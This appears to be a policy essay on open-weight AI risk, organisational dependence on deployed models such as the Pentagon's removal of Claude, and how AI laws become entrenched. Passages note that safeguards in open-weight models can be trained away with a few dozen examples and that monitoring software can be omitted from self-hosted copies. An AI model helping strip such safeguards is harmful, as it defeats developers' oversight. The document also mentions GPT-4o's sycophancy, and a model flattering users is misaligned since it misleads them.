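Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help analyse and defend against a break-in by OpenAI's test agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A model on the victim's own machines suits this work because records of a break-in contain passwords and customer data that the victim may not want to send to another company. The records also contain the attacker's code, which a hosted model's safeguards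 may block it from discussing.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, says this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both views are plausible because they concern different defenders. Hugging Face has AI engineers who can start using a new model the same day, while most hospitals depend on their suppliers to do so.

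Defenders could use hosted models, as Anthropic's partners did, but Z.ai objects that this lets a few companies decide who gets the best protection. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wants small security teams and developers of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, to have advanced tools too. Volunteers maintain some of the code that banks and governments rely on, and they may never be chosen as trusted partners.

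Openness also helps AI safety research. With the weights, researchers can study a model's inner workings and alter them to see what changes, which users of a hosted model can't do. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, outside researchers could carry out safety studies on a system close to the best then available.

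When a business runs its own copy of a model, no supplier can change it without warning, retire it or switch it off, as happened to Fable's customers in June. The business may also save money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. Some of the companies that signed the August 2026 letter against broad restrictions on open models have commercial reasons to defend these models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computers, but their customers still get the benefits.

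The last argument is that a new release adds little risk if people can already get something equivalent. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) used the term "marginal risk" for the risk beyond what existing models and other tools, such as web search, already allow. OpenAI reasoned this way before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the model might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

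### Comparing each release only with the last

This argument is often right for a single decision. If GLM-5.2 is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding a model that is no better at anything dangerous protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits.

The equivalent has to be an open-weight model, however, because the provider of a hosted model with the same ability can still withdraw it. So the leading American models' average of 28.5 steps on the simulated network is not a reason to publish the weights of a model that reaches 28.

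Small increases in risk also accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of a serious attack by no more than 10% over the previous open model. Even if every developer complies and each release looks harmless, the risk can more than double after eight releases and grow almost tenfold after 24, although nobody approved an increase that large. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each one becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

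The summer of 2026 followed this pattern in part. About six weeks after GLM-5.2, K3 got six steps further on the simulated network, and GLM-5.3 overtook the earlier open models within another month or so. An average can also hide an important change, because a few more steps can turn a failed attack into a successful one. K3 sometimes completed the attack, which until then only four publicly released closed models had done in the institutes' tests.

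A regulator could instead compare every release with a fixed limit. In the example above, a limit of twice the original risk would stop the eighth release, even though it added no more risk than the seventh. Its developer would reasonably complain that rivals had used up the allowance. A fixed limit can also become outdated, because patches may make last year's dangerous ability harmless. It would be better to limit the harm people could do with a model given present defences, and to revise the limit when those defences change. For hacking, the limit on ability might rise as software improves. For biology, where defences improve slowly, it should probably stay the same for years.

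Even a good limit on releases applies only to developers who accept it. If one country refuses to release a model and a company elsewhere publishes a similar one a month later, the refusal has delayed the release of such a model by a month. That delay may be useful if defenders are still patching.

### What a developer can do before release

AISI's researchers consider it especially important to remove dangerous material from a model's training data and to let auditors test the model with full access to its weights. Developers can also try to make the weights resist tampering, or give access in stages.

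**Filtering the training data** is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights after removing documents related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models with defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

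O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information that had been removed when it appeared in a question or came from a search tool. Results also depend on the filtering method, and a filter used for gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a niche topic or for a tendency such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can work for hacking, because a programmer who repairs a flaw and a criminal who exploits it need much of the same knowledge. K3 is also about 400 times as large as the models in the experiment, and larger models may need stricter filtering. If the filter fails, the developer may find out only after months of expensive training.

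**Resistance to tampering** means training a model so that later users cannot easily restore abilities or remove refusals. According to AISI, people can undo current protections within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo the safeguards in any model, so the practical aim is to make removing them slow and expensive.

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by weakening its hacking skills before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This is more useful than teaching a model to refuse, since refusals are easy to remove. But Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures before the release. Based on early results, Ament and colleagues thought K3.1 Pro might still be better than GLM-5.3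 at their kind of attack. Someone may also be able to train the lost skills back into it, or use the original K3 instead.

**Full-access audits** let independent testers retrain a model before its release to see how dangerous they can make it, as OpenAI's own staff did with gpt-oss. Questioning a hosted version is less informative. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 four days before the weights came out, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. Even a thorough audit can only show that a model is at least as dangerous as the testers managed to make it, and attackers will have years to try, with better tools. An audit also helps only if someone acts on a bad result. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet appear to cover open ones.

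With **staged access**, a developer hosts a model for a time and watches how people use it before deciding whether to release the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. It warned in August that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, gave selected security partners access in controlled conditions and held back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai also added software to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave that software out.

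Two weeks was too short for defenders to do much with what they learned. Finding flaws across thousands of programs takes longer than that, let alone getting hospitals to install the fixes. A delay is also much less useful when its length is set in advance, because the developer is then likely to release the weights no matter what the partners find. Z.ai could instead have promised to keep GLM-5.3 on hosted access only until software makers had fixed the most serious flaws the model could find and most users had installed the updates. Small security teams would have had to wait longer for their own copies, and Moonshot might have released a similar model in the meantime.

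## How dependence on deployed AI makes withdrawal costly

The provider of a hosted model can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable in June, but some of its customers may no longer know how to work without it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know which of its effects will matter. By the time they find out, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in 1908 thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

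Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma. He advised people to choose technologies that are easy to correct, and to keep them that way after adopting them.

### Why people stay with a technology

A process is path dependent if early events, even accidental ones, limit what people can sensibly choose later. Paul David made the idea famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), about the standard keyboard layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists could use them. W. Brian Arthur modelled the process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), where "increasing returns" means that each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next.

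Suppose that offices choose between two AI assistants, A and B, one after another in random order. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each office already using an assistant adds 0.1 to its value, because more people know how to use it and more programs work with it. At first, each office picks the assistant it prefers. Once one assistant is more than 20 offices ahead, its extra users add more than 2 to its value, so every later office chooses it, even those that would otherwise prefer the other. One of the assistants eventually gets that far ahead by chance, after about 440 choices on average.

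Suppose A is 200 offices ahead when its users discover a fault that makes it worth 5 less to each of them. An office that switched alone would gain at most 7 and lose 20, so none switches. If moving cost nothing, they would all be better off moving together.

Economists disagree about how often this traps people with a worse technology. David believed typists would have been faster on a rival keyboard designed by August Dvorak. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Dvorak seems to have been involved in the US Navy tests that favoured his design, and a 1956 government study found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that when a better technology is worth more than the cost of switching, someone can make money by helping people switch, for example by offering free training.

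Markets probably seldom ignore a large and obvious improvement for long, but this depends on someone profiting from the switch. If a faulty AI system mainly harms benefit claimants, the office that uses it may have little reason to pay for a better one. An organisation can also be stuck with a system that was the best available when it bought it, if the harm appears only later.

### How an organisation loses its way back

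An insurer might start using a hosted model to assess claims. At first its assessors check every answer, and the insurer could stop using the model the same day. Then its engineers connect the model to the programs that make payments, detect fraud and write to customers. They adjust each program to the model's answer format and usual mistakes, so a different model would need new adjustments and tests.

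After a year of good results, the insurer lets half its assessors go. The rest now review the model's decisions instead of making their own, so they get less practice, and new recruits may never learn to assess a claim from the beginning. Nobody updates the old manual, and the insurer cancels the licence for the assessors' old software. By then it buys everything from one supplier, which can raise its prices, retire the model or go out of business.

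Each of these decisions saves money and may look sensible at the time, but together they make withdrawal much harder than any one of them would. An insurer can ask its experienced assessors to write a new manual, or use its existing manual to train new assessors. If it has lost both, it first has to find someone who still knows the work.

Organisations sometimes notice that they have lost a skill and restore it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make the skill unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Enough people elsewhere still knew how to teach the subject, but an insurer that lost its own way of assessing claims might not find enough people elsewhere who knew it.

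Individual users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. At ChatGPT's size, that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Some described the model as a friend or partner and said they were grieving.

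OpenAI was always technically able to withdraw GPT-4o, and its first attempt failed only because customers complained. They often missed the model's warmth, which is hard to separate from the sycophancy that OpenAI had struggled to correct a few months earlier. People may therefore defend a model most strongly because of the trait that makes it harmful to some of them.

### Whether skill fades and returns

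The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off depending on the examination date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

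Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

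On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial that compared only those days with days when it was off would have shown an improvement with AI, although the same doctors had found adenomas more often before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

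The study has a more basic weakness, because it compared two periods and something other than AI may have changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The mix of patients also changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences and still found a fall, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The study also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The number of more advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research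 on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth at least five millimetres across in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, then fell to 36.3% after they lost it. That final rate was no different from their starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

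The Norwegian results make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors, but a smaller one is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial could not show skill fading and then returning, because it did not measure how well the doctors worked without AI during the months they had it. AI also did not improve the experienced doctors' results in Norway, so they may never have relied on it.

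Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, these findings suggest that trained doctors who use AI for a few months can probably go back to working without it. They offer little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the first day and have no earlier skill to recover.

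### Removing Claude from defence systems

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to end its dependence on one AI supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model on the department's classified networks, where staff used it mainly to search and summarise intelligence. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The order to remove Claude followed this dispute rather than a failure of the model.

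Officials expected Anthropic's products to be difficult to remove. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one official conceded that other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

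The first deadline was therefore 27 August. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March that gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's technology, which moved the deadline to 2 September. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, could grant exemptions for critical missions that had no viable alternative. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that she issued an almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May.

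Palantir hosted Claude on the military's networks. A source close to the company told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But engineers had to remove Claude from each program separately, and every replacement needed security approval. The head of one contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, its targeting system, because developers had used Anthropic's Claude Code to create many of its automated tasks.

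Some contractors could not easily tell where they were using Claude, since a supplier might have built it into a product without making this obvious. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to find every use. Staff who had learned which of Claude's answers to check also had to adapt. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

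Many people resisted or delayed the phase-out of Claude. Some staff kept building automated tasks with it, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Others searched large datasets in Excel instead of using AI. The military continued to use Claude in the war on Iran. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer said that even starting the transition there would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department was still testing replacements in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

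Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's technology, said it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September and had moved the work on Maven months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting two weeks after 10 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department stopped using Claude in early October, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), which cites a BBC story. The removal took just over seven months and finished more than a month after the first deadline.

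That was faster than the contractor's estimate, and it shows that a wealthy organisation can replace even a deeply embedded model if rivals are eager to sell it another. But seven months would be far too long if a model were dangerous. In her March memo, Davies had warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". If she was right, American forces fought a war for months with a system that posed those risks.

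The department also never found out whether it could work without AI, because it replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Having several suppliers protects the military if one leaves or falls behind, but it helps less if all the models share a fault or if analysts forget how to do the work themselves. When many institutions become this dependent on AI at once, people may gradually lose influence over how their society runs.

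It is also hard to tell how much quality the department lost. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. Another official told Vincent they could do as much work in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the gap may have had little to do with the models.

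### How AI makes switching cheaper

AI can also do much of the work of replacing software. Suppose the insurer's programs for payments, fraud checks and letters contain 500,000 lines of code written around one supplier's model. Rewriting them by hand might take a team of programmers two years, and the insurer might keep a bad system to avoid the expense. If one engineer supervising AI could finish the job in three months, the insurer could afford to leave. Where AI saves this much time, the cost of rewriting code is a weaker reason to expect lock-in.

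The savings are largest where engineers can quickly check whether the new program behaves like the old one. They can do this with automated tests if the organisation has kept them. An insurer whose only record of its rules is a model's past decisions has no such tests, and AI cannot easily reconstruct what the insurer's assessors used to know. Faster programming also does little to shorten a security review that depends on officials reading and approving documents.

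An organisation that withdraws an AI system may also lose the tool that would have helped it replace that system. Pentagon developers had used Claude Code widely, but the order that required them to rebuild their software also barred them from using it. They could have used a rival's programming tool only after it had passed its own approvals.

Faster rewriting can also make people more dependent on AI in general. The insurer's rewrite covered 500,000 lines in about 90 days, or roughly 5,500 lines a day, which is more than one engineer can read carefully. If nobody studies the new code afterwards, its owners may need AI to repair it. They would then find it harder to stop using AI altogether, even though they could switch suppliers more easily.

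### Measuring whether withdrawal is still possible

An organisation can check for dependence before anything goes wrong, most usefully by comparing how long it would need to put a substitute into service, including approvals and training, with how long it can manage on its fallback. Suppose a group of clinics books appointments with AI. A replacement would take 60 days, and receptionists could book by telephone for ten days before delays became dangerous. If the clinics discovered a serious fault, they would have to choose between a faulty system and an unsafe backlog for the remaining 50 days. They could close the gap by hiring more receptionists, or by keeping a second supplier's system connected and approved so that they could switch within a day or two.

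The more it would cost an organisation to stop using an AI system, the worse a fault would have to be before the organisation acted. If replacing the system costs $5 million and the organisation expects to use it for another three years, tolerating a fault that costs $1 million a year saves money. Managers should include slower work and retraining, as well as new software, when they estimate the cost of replacement, and they should repeat the estimate every year as more programs come to depend on the system.

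A fallback counts only if people can still use it. A manual nobody has opened for three years is little help, and so is a list of former employees who have found other jobs. The organisation should know how many current staff can do the essential work without AI, how much of the normal load they could handle, and whether they would still have the records they need. It also needs an up-to-date list of every program that uses the model, including those it buys from others. Many defence contractors lacked such a list.

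The only convincing test of whether an organisation can manage without an AI system is to switch the system off for a while and measure what happens. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Pilots practise flying by hand because they may have to take over from the autopilot.

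If AI helps doctors find more growths, some patients examined during a rehearsal without it will leave with a growth that the software would have caught. A hospital can reduce this risk by testing its doctors on recorded examinations, though a recording cannot test how well they search the bowel with the instrument. The Polish centres had days without AI because they were taking part in a trial. Without those days, nobody could have compared the doctors' unassisted work before and after the software arrived.

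## How AI laws and political bargains become hard to undo

People can revise the rules they make, as Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser point out in their defence of trial and error, but removing a rule can take far more effort than adopting it. The US Commerce Department dropped a rule on AI exports in May 2025, four months after issuing it. Congress, however, has kept a 1996 law on internet companies almost intact for 30 years, although leaders of both parties have called for its repeal.

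### Formal and functional barriers

Formal rules can make a law hard to change, and so can the interests that form around it. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call these formal and functional entrenchment.

Constitutions are the clearest example of laws that are formally hard to change. Amending the US Constitution requires ratification by three-quarters of the states, normally after a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. When federal law preempts (overrides) state law, a state legislature that opposes the federal rule cannot repeal it. It has to persuade Congress, where most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators. A country can usually leave a treaty, but it may have to give notice, and it will probably annoy its partners.

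Functional entrenchment makes a law harder to change in practice without altering the procedure for changing it. Levinson and Sachs borrow an example from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. A legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park can't pass an unrepealable ban, but it can replace the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature could quickly lift the ban, but cyclists would still have nowhere to ride until someone paid for new concrete.

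More often the obstacle is a group of people. Before the United States introduced Social Security pensions in 1935, the elderly had little political power. The programme gave them benefits to defend and the means to organise, and politicians have been wary of cutting it ever since, as President Roosevelt intended. Lawmakers can also give decisions to a court, an agency or an international body that their successors will struggle to control. Paul Starr's *Entrenchment* (2019) describes how wealth and formal rules can protect each other. Before the American Civil War, slaveholders' wealth gave them political power. The Constitution also counted three-fifths of the people they enslaved when allocating House seats, and the extra seats this gave their states helped them protect their wealth.

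A law can last without being entrenched. Laws against murder, for example, last because nearly everyone wants them. Levinson and Sachs suggest testing for entrenchment by asking whether an obstacle stops today's majority from getting its way, and whether the law is harder to remove than it was to create. Both tests are difficult to apply in the United States, where most policy changes fail anyway. Levinson and Sachs cite Martin Gilens's estimate that a policy change favoured by three-quarters of Americans has a 39% chance of becoming law.

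### How the absence of a rule can entrench

That difficulty also makes it hard to add a rule where none exists. Suppose a legislature is considering age checks for AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Before any company sells them, the checks would cost nobody any revenue. If the legislature doesn't act, children can start using AI companions without anyone having decided that they should. Three years later, one company earns $200 million a year from AI companions, a fifth of it from children. It could spend almost $40 million a year to defeat the same rule and still come out ahead. More parents than companies have a stake in the rule, but each parent has less money at stake and they don't know one another.

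Levinson and Sachs make a related point about labour law. Unions help to elect Democrats, so even leaving the rules unchanged can favour one party. Choosing not to regulate can therefore limit later options, just as regulating can.

Companies are investing heavily in AI while many of the rules are unsettled. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, put the largest companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026. Much of that spending does not depend on weak regulation, since a data centre works just as well under a law that requires safety tests. But investors who expect high profits have a reason to oppose anything that might reduce them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future, with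 more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

Supporters of AI rules also organise politically. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. A missing rule is hardest to introduce when organised companies profit from its absence and the people harmed are unorganised.

### Section 230 since 1996

Congress wrote Section 230, the best-known American law on internet companies, to correct a 1995 court ruling. A New York judge had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Another court had earlier cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not review what its users saw. Together, the two rulings gave companies a legal reason not to moderate.

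Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a remedy, which the House of Representatives approved by 420 votes to 4. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. It also lets services remove material in good faith without becoming liable for what they leave up. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's main restrictions on indecent material but left Section 230 in place.

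Courts soon interpreted Section 230 broadly. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who then received abusive and threatening calls. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL from liability even after it knew about the posts. Other courts followed, and companies such as YouTube and Facebook grew under a rule that let them carry other people's material without checking it first. Small forums and Wikipedia also came to rely on it.

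By the end of 2020 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden had called for the repeal of Section 230. Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it did not repeal the section, and Congress overrode him. Republicans mostly complained that platforms removed too much, and Democrats that they removed too little. In 2024 the leading Republican and Democrat on the responsible House committee drafted a bill to end Section 230 after 2025, hoping that a deadline would force Congress to agree on a replacement, but the bill never passed.

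Congress has made only one large cut to websites' legal protection, in 2018, when it removed some of it for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days. Yet by March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence in only one case, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

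Section 230 clearly meets Levinson and Sachs's second test, since Congress created it almost unanimously and has barely been able to change it. The first test is harder to apply, because a majority may well oppose the present law, but no majority has ever agreed on a replacement. An old compromise can survive this way for decades, even if few people would choose it again.

Section 230 may matter less for AI than its age suggests. A chatbot composes its own answers, so they are not obviously information that somebody else provided. Cox and Wyden have both argued that their law does not cover such answers, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that courts have been rejecting it as a defence for chatbots. Judges can therefore stop an entrenched law from extending to a new technology, even when legislators cannot agree to repeal it.

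### AI rules that governments have loosened

The AI rules that governments reversed or loosened in 2025 and 2026 were much newer. The Biden administration's rule on AI diffusion, meaning the spread of AI technology abroad, covered chips and the weights of some closed models. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

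Repealing the rule was easy because the Commerce Department could act without Congress. Chip makers such as Nvidia wanted the rule gone, and no company had yet built a business that depended on it. After five years, data-centre owners in the 18 favoured countries might have defended the limits, since they would have kept foreign competitors short of chips.

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. It required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators first postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then sued over it, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14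 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many important requirements for safety and testing.

The critics of the original law may have been right that it was unworkable, and Polis had reservations when he signed it. But Colorado changed the law before any company had to follow it, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

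Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to wait until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even this postponement required new legislation. The Act's bans on certain practices had applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

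In all three cases, governments weakened the rules before companies had to meet the main requirements, when the fewest people had anything to lose from a change. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but this is what one would expect if companies can calculate the cost of a new law before its beneficiaries notice any benefit.

### The struggle over federal preemption

The same companies have had less success in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because several senators who wanted preemption joined the majority after a compromise collapsed. Republican lawmakers tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Congress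 left the proposal out of that year's defence bill.

President Trump then acted alone. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, the states' own use of AI, and certain other subjects.

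Trump's executive order on state AI laws cannot repeal them, and the next president could revoke it in a day, but some of its effects could last longer. The order told agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that sign a binding agreement not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. If the task force persuades the Supreme Court that such laws unconstitutionally interfere with trade between states, that ruling would stand even if the order were revoked. A state may also weaken or repeal its law before a court rules. The federal suit may have influenced Colorado's legislators, though they had been retreating from their law before Trump signed the order.

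In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

Proposals in Congress to limit state AI laws have become narrower. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new obligations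 on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for organisations that use AI and rules to protect children.

At the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan wants "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

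Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the law bars states from setting stricter deadlines, California cannot require reports within three days, even if it finds that 15 is too slow. If the law allows stricter deadlines, California can try three days and other states can learn from the results. But developers may then find it simplest to follow California's rule everywhere, which would give one state's voters a lot of influence over the rest.

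A ceiling would also be harder to correct. Reformers would need Congress to act again to raise it, over the objections of companies that had organised themselves around a single national rule. By then, states might have dismissed the staff who understood AI. If the law was a bargain in which developers accepted audits in return for freedom from state rules, both sides might also refuse to reopen it for fear of losing what they had gained.

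### If courts decide that weights are speech

A court could create a stronger barrier than any of these. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to limit speech, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects computer source code. It is unclear whether the amendment also protects a model's weights, as Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

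Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression.

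The argument about weights is separate from the argument about a model's outputs. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and because companies make editorial choices when they train a model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot may name a favourite Beatle whom nobody at the company prefers, so its answer is hardly a message from one person to another. The Lawfare article still accepts that the First Amendment limits some AI laws.

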